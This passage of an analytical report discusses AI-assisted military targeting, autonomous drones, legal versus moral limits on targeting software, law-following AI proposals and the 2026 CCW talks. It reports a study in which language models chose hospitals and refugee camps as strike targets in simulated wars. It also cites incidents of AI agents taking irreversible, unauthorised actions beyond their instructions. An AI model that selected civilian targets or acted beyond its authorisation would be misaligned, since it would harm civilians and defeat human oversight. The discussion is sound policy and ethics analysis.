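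Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* also reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on its own to attack the school. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan thinks outdated intelligence, rather than AI itself, was probably the cause. This is compatible with the officials' account, because an old record put the school on the target list and staff who trusted the software too much may have missed a chance to take it off.

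Whether the evidence excuses the strike depends on whose evidence counts. The officers who prepared the target may have seen nothing on their screens to suggest a school, but their government held a record of the changes, and anyone could have bought the satellite images. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime.

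Palantir has since added a tool to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the tool told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. It could prevent similar mistakes about buildings. Judgements of liability would need much more recent records, because a banker can stop financing a war in an afternoon, while turning a barracks into a school takes months.

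The American military has acknowledged using AI-assisted targeting in at least one other fatal strike. Marijan reports that The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died in Iraq in 2024, as the first publicly known victim of such a strike. The acknowledgement alone does not show that AI caused his death.

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts believe the drone selected its final target without a human operator. They say an operator programmed it to fly to the petrol station, and its onboard software then searched for a target, such as a propane tank.

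The experts point out that the drone had no antenna for contact with an operator and carried a small Nvidia computer. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that a missing antenna would not prove the drone chose its own target, because it could have been following a programmed route. The experts' stronger evidence is code on the computer, which they say shows what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. But the experts work for one side in the war, and the New York Times did not publish pictures of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at a research centre in Washington, says this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, if the findings hold.

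If the experts are right, a person chose the petrol station and the software selected an object there, without determining whether anyone was a soldier, let alone responsible for the war. Meduza's description of how the drone worked also includes no check for people near the tanks. The drone missed the tanks and hit the wall of a building next to the station.

### Language models choosing targets

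Armies are also testing language models as planning assistants, which raises the question of what such models do when they already know a target is civilian. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three language models in simulated air wars between six fictional countries, with one model controlling all six countries in each simulation. Each model played 30 simulations of 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to military strikes. Five were attacks on plainly civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Another five were attacks on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and the military.

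| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Drinkall also used real attacks to estimate how many civilians would die in a strike on each civilian or dual-use target. The average estimate for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A model that seems restrained at the start of a crisis may therefore recommend more harmful attacks later.

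Attacks on civilian targets were a small share of the models' actions. The six countries could together take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so if LLaMA-3.1 used them all, about 1.4 per cent were such attacks. That is still alarming when the targets include hospitals, and no plausible theory of liability would permit an attack on everyone in a refugee camp. The list named these places, so the models could not have mistaken them for military sites, and better sensors would not have prevented the choices.

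The results are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend such attacks in a real war. Half of the 30 options were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, as Drinkall acknowledges. He did not run the same test on human officers, so it is unclear whether they would have done better. He tested three general-purpose models rather than versions adapted for military use. All three are now old, and newer models might choose differently.

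### Recognising surrender

Surrender seems to be a much easier test for a machine, because a soldier who surrenders is trying to make himself understood. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that a machine would have to work out his intentions, which it cannot do. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* answers that the law does not require mind-reading, because the soldier has to make his intention clear, for example by putting down his weapon and raising his hands, or by showing a white flag. It argues that machines can reliably recognise such signals, and cites reports that some South Korean sentry systems can call on people to surrender and recognise several signs that they are doing so.

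The legal point is right, but those reports do not establish how well such a system would work in smoke, at night or when a soldier can raise only one arm. Designers can at least make the weapon hold its fire whenever a gesture might be surrender. This would save people whose surrender was unclear, but it would also let some enemies escape or exploit the rule. Pretending to surrender in order to attack violates the law of war.

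Wounded soldiers are harder to recognise, because an unconscious man gives no signal. As with the helicopter crew and the infantry in the trench, the law expects less of a distant weapon than of a soldier standing over the man. But *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* says that an autonomous weapon would be unlawful if it was certain to kill every enemy soldier, because the law bans ordering that there be no survivors. An army could comply without much machine judgement by limiting the weapon to a single strike, so that it could not then attack the people it had wounded.

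The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol would require more, because it treats a defenceless enemy as out of the fight even if he has not laid down his arms. The article rejects this view, arguing that someone who has been neither captured nor incapacitated can still choose to fight. If the commentary is right, a drone hunting a soldier across open ground would have to recognise when he had become defenceless, even if he never raised his hands.

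## Legal rules or a moral standard as the limit on AI targeting

An army that lets software select targets has to settle in advance whom the software may attack or put forward for attack. Where law and morality agree, as they do about a hospital ward, it makes no difference which of them the designers use. Where they differ, the army has four main options:

1. Law only: the system may attack anyone its orders cover, so long as the law allows it.
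2. Law plus restraint: the law is the outer limit. Moral rules may stop an attack that the law permits, but they never permit one that the law forbids.
3. Moral override: a moral standard may set the law aside in both directions.
4. Referral: when law and morality may differ, the system stops and passes the case to a person.

### Three cases

The law protects the minister, whom a defending army's drone has found alone on the country road. A small unit hiding in enemy territory has an armed robot guarding its prisoners, and the law also protects the one who will certainly raise the alarm if the unit lets him go. Another drone is circling over an enemy conscript sitting in a trench ten minutes before an agreed ceasefire. On the usual reading, the law does not protect him, although his death would achieve nothing.

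| Design | Minister | Dangerous prisoner | Conscript before the ceasefire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law only | Holds fire | Holds fire | Fires if ordered |
| Law plus restraint | Holds fire | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Moral override | May fire | May fire | Holds fire |
| Referral | Asks a person | Asks a person | Asks a person |

The entries for moral override assume that the designers follow McMahan. If they followed Meisels, the system would spare the minister and the prisoner as well. Software that applied McMahan's theory correctly would spare almost everyone on the defenders' side, which no invading army would accept.

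Referral leaves the choice of standard open, because the officer who receives the minister's case still has to decide whether to follow the law or his own moral judgement. If he orders the strike and the drone obeys, the result is the same as under moral override, only later. If the drone would refuse the order, asking the officer serves no purpose. Referral is therefore most useful in the conscript's case, where the officer can lawfully order the strike or decline to.

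The officer may also be unreachable. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) explains that militaries want autonomous weapons partly because remote control needs a constant link to an operator. Submarines have to stay silent in combat to avoid detection, an enemy would probably attack communication satellites early in a major war, and air combat may leave only seconds for a decision. Designers therefore have to choose what the system does when no officer can respond in time. If it holds fire, it works like law plus restraint, and if it fires on any lawful target, it works like law only.

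Only some of these designs have defenders in print. *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) quotes the researcher Nay, who says the target for AI systems in general should be "democratically endorsed law". That is close to the law-only design, but democratic endorsement is a weaker reason in war, because dictatorships as well as democracies negotiate the treaties on targeting. The nearest defence of a law-only design for weapons comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who wants machines that obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, calls legal compliance arguably necessary but not sufficient for a morally acceptable autonomous weapon, which leaves room for law plus restraint.

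None of these writers proposes moral override for a weapon, but a similar idea appears in a debate about AI outside war. A reader of *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an early informal statement of the idea, objected that if a law is a good idea in all circumstances, a system guided by human preferences will comply with it anyway. The reply was that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it in pursuit of their goals. This reply is stronger in war, because the people in danger do not share the preferences of whoever programmed the weapon.

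### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated software for keeping a robot's use of force within the law. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. If the proposed action would use lethal force, the governor works through these steps:

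1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a cultural landmark.
2. It checks whether the sensors have identified the target with enough confidence. Commanders set the threshold before the mission.
3. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. Others come from the rules of engagement, which are the army's own orders for that mission. A single violation blocks the attack.
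4. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If no obligation applies, the robot does not fire.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for the option that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. It then compares that harm with the importance of the target, on a scale from one to five, and blocks the attack if the harm is too great.

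When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which rule was responsible. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot treats him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly troops so that they can take him prisoner.

The team tested this in a simulator. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside the zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point where dropping a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might still kill the people in the taxi.

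Both results depended on facts the team supplied. The weapon data were hypothetical, and the researchers acknowledged assuming that future machines would identify targets accurately. The demonstration therefore showed that software can apply a list of rules to a described situation, but it gave no evidence that a drone could describe a real situation correctly.

The prohibitions would protect the minister and the prisoner, but not the conscript. The governor lets the drone fire only if an obligation requires the attack and no prohibition forbids it, so legal permission to kill the conscript is not enough. But the drone could fire if his enemy's rules of engagement required attacks on all occupied trenches until noon. The governor can therefore be stricter than the law, but commanders decide how strict it is, and they need not have moral reasons.

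A companion program, the responsibility advisor, makes the operator explicitly accept responsibility before the mission and handles overrides. According to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, these include a negative override, which lets a person stop an attack. An override that let an officer order an attack the governor had blocked would be far more dangerous. The minister's protection would then depend on the officer, who may be just as sure as the defenders in the example that this case is exceptional.

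Arkin argues for building such machines on the grounds that they need only do better than soldiers, who often break the law. Schieman reports that Arkin cites a US Army survey of soldiers returning from Iraq, some of whom were tolerant of abuse and torture. A robot feels no anger or fear, and its designers can make it wait for better evidence before firing.

### Rules that are almost absolute

Schieman thinks following the law is much harder than a list of prohibitions suggests. Some rules depend on a single vague word, such as the duty in the 1977 Protocol to take all "reasonable" precautions in attacks at sea or in the air. Some can be understood only alongside other rules and past interpretations. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", and lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination in wartime. Software that matched only the words might not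 connect that rule to a missile strike on a minister's car.

Schieman's main worry is about systems that learn from examples instead of written rules. He says a model trained on thousands of lawful decisions to attack or hold fire would not learn that deliberately targeting civilians is always illegal, and that "at best, it would learn something closely resembling that law". It might learn to spare civilians other things being equal, which is a very different rule.

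Tests would seldom reveal the difference. A model that spared civilians unless the stakes were enormous would pass nearly all of them, because hardly any test includes a civilian whose death would end a war. Once deployed, it might attack the minister. The army would have asked for a model that follows only the law and unknowingly received one that sometimes overrides the law on crude moral grounds.

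Schieman also argued that learned systems perform poorly in situations unlike their training data. That objection has weakened as language models have improved, and developers can now give a model the text of the law and ask it to reason about a case. But a model may state a rule correctly and still break it. In the simulated air wars described earlier, language models selected hospitals and refugee camps as targets even though the list of options plainly identified them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also cites published incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions and took irreversible, unauthorised actions.

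An army could put a separate program like Arkin's governor between a learned model and the weapon. The ban on attacking civilians would then be absolute in the code, whatever the model had learned. This is an improvement, but the governor would still rely on the model's description of the target. If the model labelled the minister a military commander, the ban would not apply. Someone would have to test the labels as thoroughly as the rules, especially for people whose deaths would bring a large military benefit.

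### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that designers make AI agents refuse to break the law, even when the people they work for tell them to. They define an AI agent as a system that can do anything at a computer as well as a human expert can. Because current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability, they do not want engineers to translate a small set of laws into code, as Arkin's team did. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights.

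They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their principals loyally and obey the law only when that is useful. They compare a henchman to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the police will not stop him. A military henchman would advise against killing the minister if the army was likely to be caught, but not if the army could blame somebody else.

The proposal draws on agency law, which governs people who act for others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation, quotes the proposal's claim that this law has always rested on the assumption that agents would have their own obligation to obey the law. Without that obligation, an employer could profit by having others break the law for him. Soldiers have a similar duty to refuse clearly illegal orders.

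O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a US president in 2032 who is losing an election and secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent, a senator. They say the assassination would be murder and also an unlawful attack on a civilian under the law of war. The proposal therefore covers military systems at least when the order is plainly illegal, and its supporters think the case for it is strongest where agents exercise government power. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say it is essential to verify that agents will obey the law before giving them such power.

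The example also shows a danger in moral override. The president could tell the agents that the senator was responsible for a grave threat to the country. The senator would be a civilian even if this were true, so an agent that followed the law would not have to assess the claim. But one that used a moral standard to identify liable civilians would have to assess it, probably using information that the president's staff had chosen.

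The proposal covers less of ordinary targeting. Its definition includes software that ranks targets or plans a cyberattack, but O'Keefe and colleagues treat robotics as a separate field and set it aside, so the definition does not clearly cover an armed drone. Blycha and colleagues propose a different system, in which software checks each act of an AI agent against rules linked to an identified legal person, and they expressly include autonomous weapons in their definition of an agent.

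O'Keefe and colleagues have also not decided which laws agents should follow or how much legal risk they may take. They would accept that an agent might sometimes do something it rates as possibly illegal. That may be sensible for a minor tax rule, but the legality of an attack often depends on whether the expected harm to civilians is "excessive", and an agent allowed to take a lot of legal risk could recommend many attacks that a court would condemn.

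Intent is another difficulty. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many areas of law use concepts, including intent, that do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues provisionally ask whether a human who did the same thing would probably have broken the law. This test works for the senator but is harder to apply if the minister visits a command bunker. Suppose software instructed to end the war quickly recommends bombing the bunker at three o'clock, when he will be inside. A human planner who picked that hour to kill him would be aiming at a civilian, but another planner might pick it because more officers would be there. Engineers could test the software by telling it that the minister had cancelled his visit and checking whether it still recommended three o'clock.

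The proposal does not protect the conscript, since killing him is lawful on the usual reading. But designers could still add moral limits, so a supporter of law-following AI could accept legal limits alone or moral limits as well.

### Whether added restraint is safer

The argument for allowing moral rules only to add restraint begins with the fact that a wrongful killing is irreversible. When a drone wrongly holds fire instead, someone can often attack the target later or by other means.

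This difference matters more for software than for soldiers, because an army can install the same program in a thousand drones. If a soldier mistakes a farmer's shovel for a rifle, the soldier beside him may see it correctly, but drones with the same fault could all make that mistake on the same night. When few civilians are liable, a classifier would often flag people wrongly, so a general permission to attack liable civilians would be especially dangerous in software.

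Scale is another reason to go beyond the law in protecting soldiers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* observes that laws written for people may be inadequate when something harmless for people to do is done by AI at superhuman speed or scale. One of its examples is the manipulation of financial markets. Killing enemy soldiers is never harmless, but the rules on it may have a similar weakness. In past wars, many soldiers who were lawful targets survived because their enemies were tired, short of ammunition or unwilling to shoot. A large fleet of cheap drones could attack every such soldier it found.

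But refusing a strike can also lead to deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that drones refuse 100 lawful strikes because the software finds no purpose that the deaths would serve. The software is right in 50 cases. In each of the other 50, the target will kill five people unless somebody else stops him. The number of people killed as a result of the refusals therefore depends on how often somebody else stops the target.

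| Threatening targets stopped by other means | Lives lost through refusing | Purposeless killings avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 25 of 50 | 125 | 50 |

So the argument from correction is strong only when an army can correct a refusal in time. A thousand drones can also repeat the same wrongful refusal, just as they can repeat the same wrongful strike. An enemy who discovers that the drones hold fire near children has a reason to keep children near his guns. A commander whose drone refuses to fire may also turn to artillery, which could kill more bystanders than the drone would have.

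These objections count against broad rules of restraint more than narrow ones. The conscript's case requires a rule that the system should not kill someone when his death would protect nobody and bring no military advantage. A refusal that correctly follows this rule leads to no deaths. Designers could limit the rule to clear cases, such as the last minutes before a confirmed ceasefire, and let the ordinary legal rules apply when the threat is uncertain. The drone would then spare fewer people but also make fewer mistakes that lead to deaths.

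The minister's case is a more serious objection to this design, because thousands of people may die if he is spared. A supporter has to accept that a machine which never attacks protected people will sometimes produce a much worse result than one that does. The best reply is McMahan's argument against making an exception in the law. Software would use the exception whenever its data appeared to show a case like the minister's, and the enemy could install the same software. This is a reason to design the system to refuse, but it does not settle what an officer should do if he has excellent evidence about one minister.

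People also disagree about whose morality should provide the added restraint. A strict follower of McMahan would stop an invader's drones from firing at defending soldiers, while Benbaji would allow them to. Despite their different theories, McMahan, Dill and Shue would all reject killing the conscript. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins defend a version of equality between soldiers in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, but they hold that a soldier is still wronged if his enemy kills him wantonly. An army could adopt a rule against purposeless killing without choosing between these theories.

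Another worry is that machines with moral rules would not carry out some lawful orders. Commanders need to know what their weapons will do, and troops may die if a weapon they rely on fails to fire at a critical moment. It also matters who wrote the rules, because if a company puts its own moral views into the software, its staff could prevent an elected government from fighting a lawful defensive war the way that government chose.

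A government can avoid much of this problem by writing the added limits itself and telling commanders about them before a mission. Armies already do this through rules of engagement, which often forbid attacks that the law would allow. A drone that holds fire under such a rule is obeying an earlier order. For limits that go beyond the law, the army could also let a named officer override the drone's refusal and record his reason. It should not let anyone override the legal prohibitions, because that would again permit attacks on ministers and prisoners. This policy combines law plus restraint with a limited form of referral.

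This combination is easier to use in a decision-support system. If the software leaves a soldier off its list, an analyst can still add him, so a wrong refusal stops nobody from acting. But busy analysts may look only at the names on the list and not notice who is missing.

### Whether the permission to kill soldiers covers machines

All four designs assume that a machine may kill some enemy soldiers. Skerker and colleagues question this, even for a machine that follows the law perfectly. Their argument starts from the permission that soldiers on both sides are supposed to have:

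1. People have a duty to support just institutions, including those that protect people in other countries.
2. A soldier can therefore be regarded as giving up, to enemy soldiers who follow the rules, his right not to be attacked. They give up the same right to him.
3. A person can give up a right in this way only to someone who can have duties in return, which requires understanding the value of human life.
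4. A machine cannot understand this, because it has no life or plans of its own that matter to it and cannot fear death.
5. An officer cannot pass his permission on to something that could not have received it directly.

They conclude that an officer who sends an autonomous weapon to kill enemy soldiers wrongs them, even if human soldiers could permissibly have killed the same people. They compare the officer to a business executive who tries to hand his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. They think that sending children or trained dogs to kill enemy soldiers would also wrong those soldiers.

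The argument is not an objection to all killing from a distance. A soldier who fires a rifle selects the target himself. An officer who launches a missile from a submarine also chooses what to attack, and he can understand what he is doing even if he never sees the result.

Skerker and colleagues consider a strong objection to the view that killing with autonomous weapons is a special wrong. A simple autonomous weapon is only a tool, so the officer who uses it is the one who kills. If a weapon became sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, it would seem to be a moral agent, and soldiers could waive their rights against it as they do against each other. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons, but reply that a sophisticated one could follow the rules well without any moral understanding. It might do better than soldiers because it makes fewer factual mistakes,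 such as taking a camera for a gun, and fewer practical ones, such as reacting too slowly.

This reply shows that a very capable machine need not be a moral agent, but not that the officer has stopped being the killer. Skerker and colleagues also say that an accountant who is allowed to see a client's papers may not send them to another firm. But she may run them through her own software, even if she cannot predict exactly which entries it will flag. An officer who chooses the area, the time and the kind of target seems to be in a similar position, provided he has good reason to expect the weapon to attack only those targets. If he knows almost nothing about whom it will attack, it is much harder to say he selected its targets.

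The objection also matters less on McMahan's theory, which does not depend on an exchange of rights. If an invading soldier is liable, it is unclear why he would regain his right to life because a machine is about to stop him. The Polish volunteer keeps his right to life whether his killer is a man or a robot. Skerker and colleagues say they aim to explain why many people feel horror at the idea of robots killing human beings. They do not claim to refute McMahan, and they leave open whether good consequences could outweigh the wrong.

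Sparrow bases a similar objection on respect. Drawing on Thomas Nagel, he argues that an attacker must stand in a personal relation to his enemy and acknowledge the features that make the enemy a legitimate target, and that a robot cannot do this. But he concedes that the strongest form of his argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool people use to kill, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention. He still thinks conventions about respect can matter enough to support a ban.

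Conventions can change, though, and soldiers now accept other weapons that once seemed dishonourable. Skerker and colleagues add that other weapons people regard as evil in themselves, such as poison gas, cause needless suffering, while an autonomous weapon need not. A soldier might also feel more respected by a machine that reliably detected his surrender than by a frightened man who shot him anyway.

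The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons often compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons calmly and acts on his conclusions. Psychological research suggests that real soldiers in combat frequently do none of this. This is a good answer to the claim that soldiers would make more humane decisions than machines. Skerker and colleagues can reply that their argument requires only that a soldier be capable of acting for moral reasons, even if he doesn't do so when he fires. But it is then hard to see how a soldier's unused ability to reflect on the value of a life benefits the enemy he kills.

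These objections apply less to decision-support systems, because a person approves each attack. But they would apply again if that person approved every name too quickly to have really chosen any of them.

### A machine with no life to defend

Another argument for restraint, independent of respect and the exchange of rights, is that a robot has no life to protect. A soldier who sees a figure with a long object at night may have to fire before he is sure, because waiting could kill him, whereas a robot would risk only damage. Arkin uses this point to argue for autonomous weapons, since designers can make a robot accept more danger while it gathers better evidence about a target.

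The point can also support a stricter conclusion, that a robot should not kill anyone it could stop in another way. McMahan thinks a person must accept losing a finger to spare a barely responsible attacker a worse injury. If so, an army must presumably risk losing a machine to spare a conscript's life, at least when it can afford to replace the machine. A robot that can block a road, take a man's rifle or wait for him to surrender has much less reason to shoot him than a soldier would.

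This changes the case of the dangerous prisoner, because the hidden unit could leave its robot behind to guard him while the soldiers escape. The robot needs no rations, and its later capture by the enemy would not endanger the soldiers so long as it held no useful information. The unit would have to leave the prisoner food and water and make sure the robot released him after a fixed time. If this worked, the unit would have no defensive reason to kill him, even on McMahan's theory.

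But robots usually protect people as well as themselves. If a machine is defending a village from an attacking column, losing the machine may mean losing the village. Most drones also cannot capture anyone, and an enemy who knew that robots never used lethal force could walk past them. Because a robot has no life of its own to defend, it loses self-defence as a reason for killing, but it can still have to defend others. No robot could easily capture the minister on the road, and killing him would still save thousands of people, so his protection has to come from the legal prohibition.

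## Limits that states and companies have set on AI targeting

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the ordinary law of war governs them. For more than ten years, states have discussed adding new rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that regulates different weapons through separate protocols. Armies and software companies have also set their own limits. Some only restate the law, while others would stop a machine from attacking people whom a soldier may lawfully kill.

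### The text agreed in Geneva

On 4 September 2026, a CCW group of government experts agreed by consensus on a set of elements for a future instrument. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the group's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without its operator intervening, and can cause death. The definition excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out decide on the specific target and time.

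A United Nations transcript of the closing session records the chair's answer to delegations that asked what happens when users choose a group of targets. For the weapon not to count as autonomous, users must have picked out the group themselves, for instance a particular enemy formation. If they name only a class, such as tanks, and the software finds the tanks, the weapon counts as autonomous. A weapon capable of working this way also counts, even if its makers designed it mainly for something else. On this reading, the drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would probably count as autonomous, if the Ukrainian experts are right about how it worked.

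The text calls for human judgement and control, and lists ways for states to provide them. Weapons should operate under a responsible human command. States should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and should make it possible to shut a weapon down where feasible. They should also guard against users trusting the machine too much, and they cannot transfer responsibility for a weapon's use to the machine.

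None of this requires anyone to look at each target before the weapon fires. Turkey put on record its understanding that the text does not require constant direct human control and adds no standard to existing law. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Panama regretted that practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control had not been kept. An army could apparently comply by setting the area, the hours and the kind of target in advance, provided it had good reason to expect the weapon's use to remain lawful.

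That expectation depends on how predictable the weapon is, and the final text is weaker on this point than the drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, or the design and development of weapons. The organisation blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. However, the chair said that the risk-reduction measures are still based on a requirement that users can understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

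Two other cuts affect the choice of standard. The text no longer refers to ethical considerations, and Human Rights Watch says the text's scope has narrowed from all international law to the law of war. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (December 2025) had affirmed that human rights law also applies to autonomous weapons. The narrower scope would matter for an operation like the American boat strikes, where it is disputed whether an armed conflict exists. Human rights law still applies when a document omits it, but an army that used this text as its checklist might never ask whether it was in an armed conflict.

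### The call for new prohibitions

On 25 August 2026, according to Outlook India (2026), the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC renewed their call for international rules. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose behaviour users cannot predict, and restricts the rest.

The first ban would mostly make existing duties more specific, since a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians or estimate the harm to bystanders. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) goes further, claiming that users of autonomous weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck". This is plausible for a drone that searches a town for an hour, but much less so for a ship's defensive gun, whose crew can expect it to fire at incoming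 missiles and can see what else is nearby.

The second ban is stricter than the law. It would prohibit autonomous weapons from targeting the conscript in the trench, whether before the ceasefire or a month earlier, though a soldier may lawfully shoot him. The ban needs no theory of liability, since it would protect volunteers and war criminals as well as reluctant conscripts. But whom it protects would have little to do with anyone's responsibility. A drone could presumably still attack a tank and kill the four conscripts inside, because its target was the tank, but it could not attack a general walking across a field.

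The best defence of limiting machines to attacking military equipment is the practical one that they will probably make fewer mistakes about protected people, even if some of the soldiers they kill have done nothing to become liable to attack. A tank has a shape and a heat signature that few civilian vehicles share, and it cannot surrender with a gesture that a camera might miss. A man with a long object may be a farmer, a medic or a soldier trying to surrender.

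Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that international humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions. He accepted that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. In a paper of 4 November, the United States likewise said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians.

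The objection is right about the central prohibitions. A machine that killed the minister would break an existing rule, and a second treaty against it would change little. The objection is weaker where a general rule leaves matters to judgement, such as how long a weapon may search before its information is out of date. Austria's delegate warned that without clearer law, each country would develop its own interpretation. If Russia decides for itself what counts as control, other states will have very little way to check whether it has kept its promise of control.

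### The review conference of November 2026

In a working paper, the ICRC called the August draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding instrument. After the September cuts, it complained that the experts had only confirmed general principles and had left out a ban on unpredictable weapons, which it said had broad support.

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. They endorsed the September elements and considered several plans for the next stage, which 日本時事新聞 sets out.

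| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five other states | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

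Under the adopted decision, the experts are to draw up an instrument by consensus and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol, but the text does not use the word "negotiate". *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

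Both reactions are fair. The previous mandate, from 2023, asked only for elements of an instrument, and the experts must now write the instrument itself. But a single state can still block it. In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of a binding agreement in November too.

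The 163 states could try to write a treaty elsewhere. South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the talks this way, and the Japanese report points out that a protocol binds only the states that join it. Japan could accept limits while its neighbours went on building weapons without restriction. This is a serious drawback, though a treaty can influence states that stay outside it, as Additional Protocol I has influenced the United States.

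### Legal review of new weapons

Existing law includes one check before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The September text also refers to such reviews, but Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, stated for the record that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations.

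Reviewers can test a few samples of a rifle and expect the rest to behave the same way for years, but software can change after a review. Suppose reviewers approve a drone that recognises artillery, and six months later an update teaches it to recognise trucks. They have not examined the new version, which may confuse an army truck with an ambulance. The experts in Geneva did not settle when a modification requires a new review. France listed this among the gaps in the text, along with technical standards for testing and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The United States also wanted more work on when and how to review modifications.

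Passing a review also does not make every later use of a weapon lawful. A weapon that can distinguish warships from fishing boats on the open sea may pass, and a commander may later use it unlawfully in a crowded harbour. Reviewers can attach conditions, such as a ban on using it near civilian shipping, but these work only if the commander obeys them. Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their reviewers' findings. It is also unclear whether the article covers software that only proposes targets, because such software may not count as a weapon, even if it determines which names an officer sees.

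### "Appropriate" human judgement

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense revised in 2023. Its best-known provision requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate the weapons must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

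The directive also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Testers must show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input. Several kinds of weapon need no senior review, including some operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary may waive the senior review but not the legal review.

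American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible standard that varies with the weapon, the place and the task. It does not require a person to approve each target. An officer might satisfy it by sending a drone to destroy any rocket launcher it finds in an uninhabited valley between two and four o'clock. The officer would have judged that the valley contains launchers and no civilians, and that the drone can recognise a launcher, but would not have chosen which launcher it hits.

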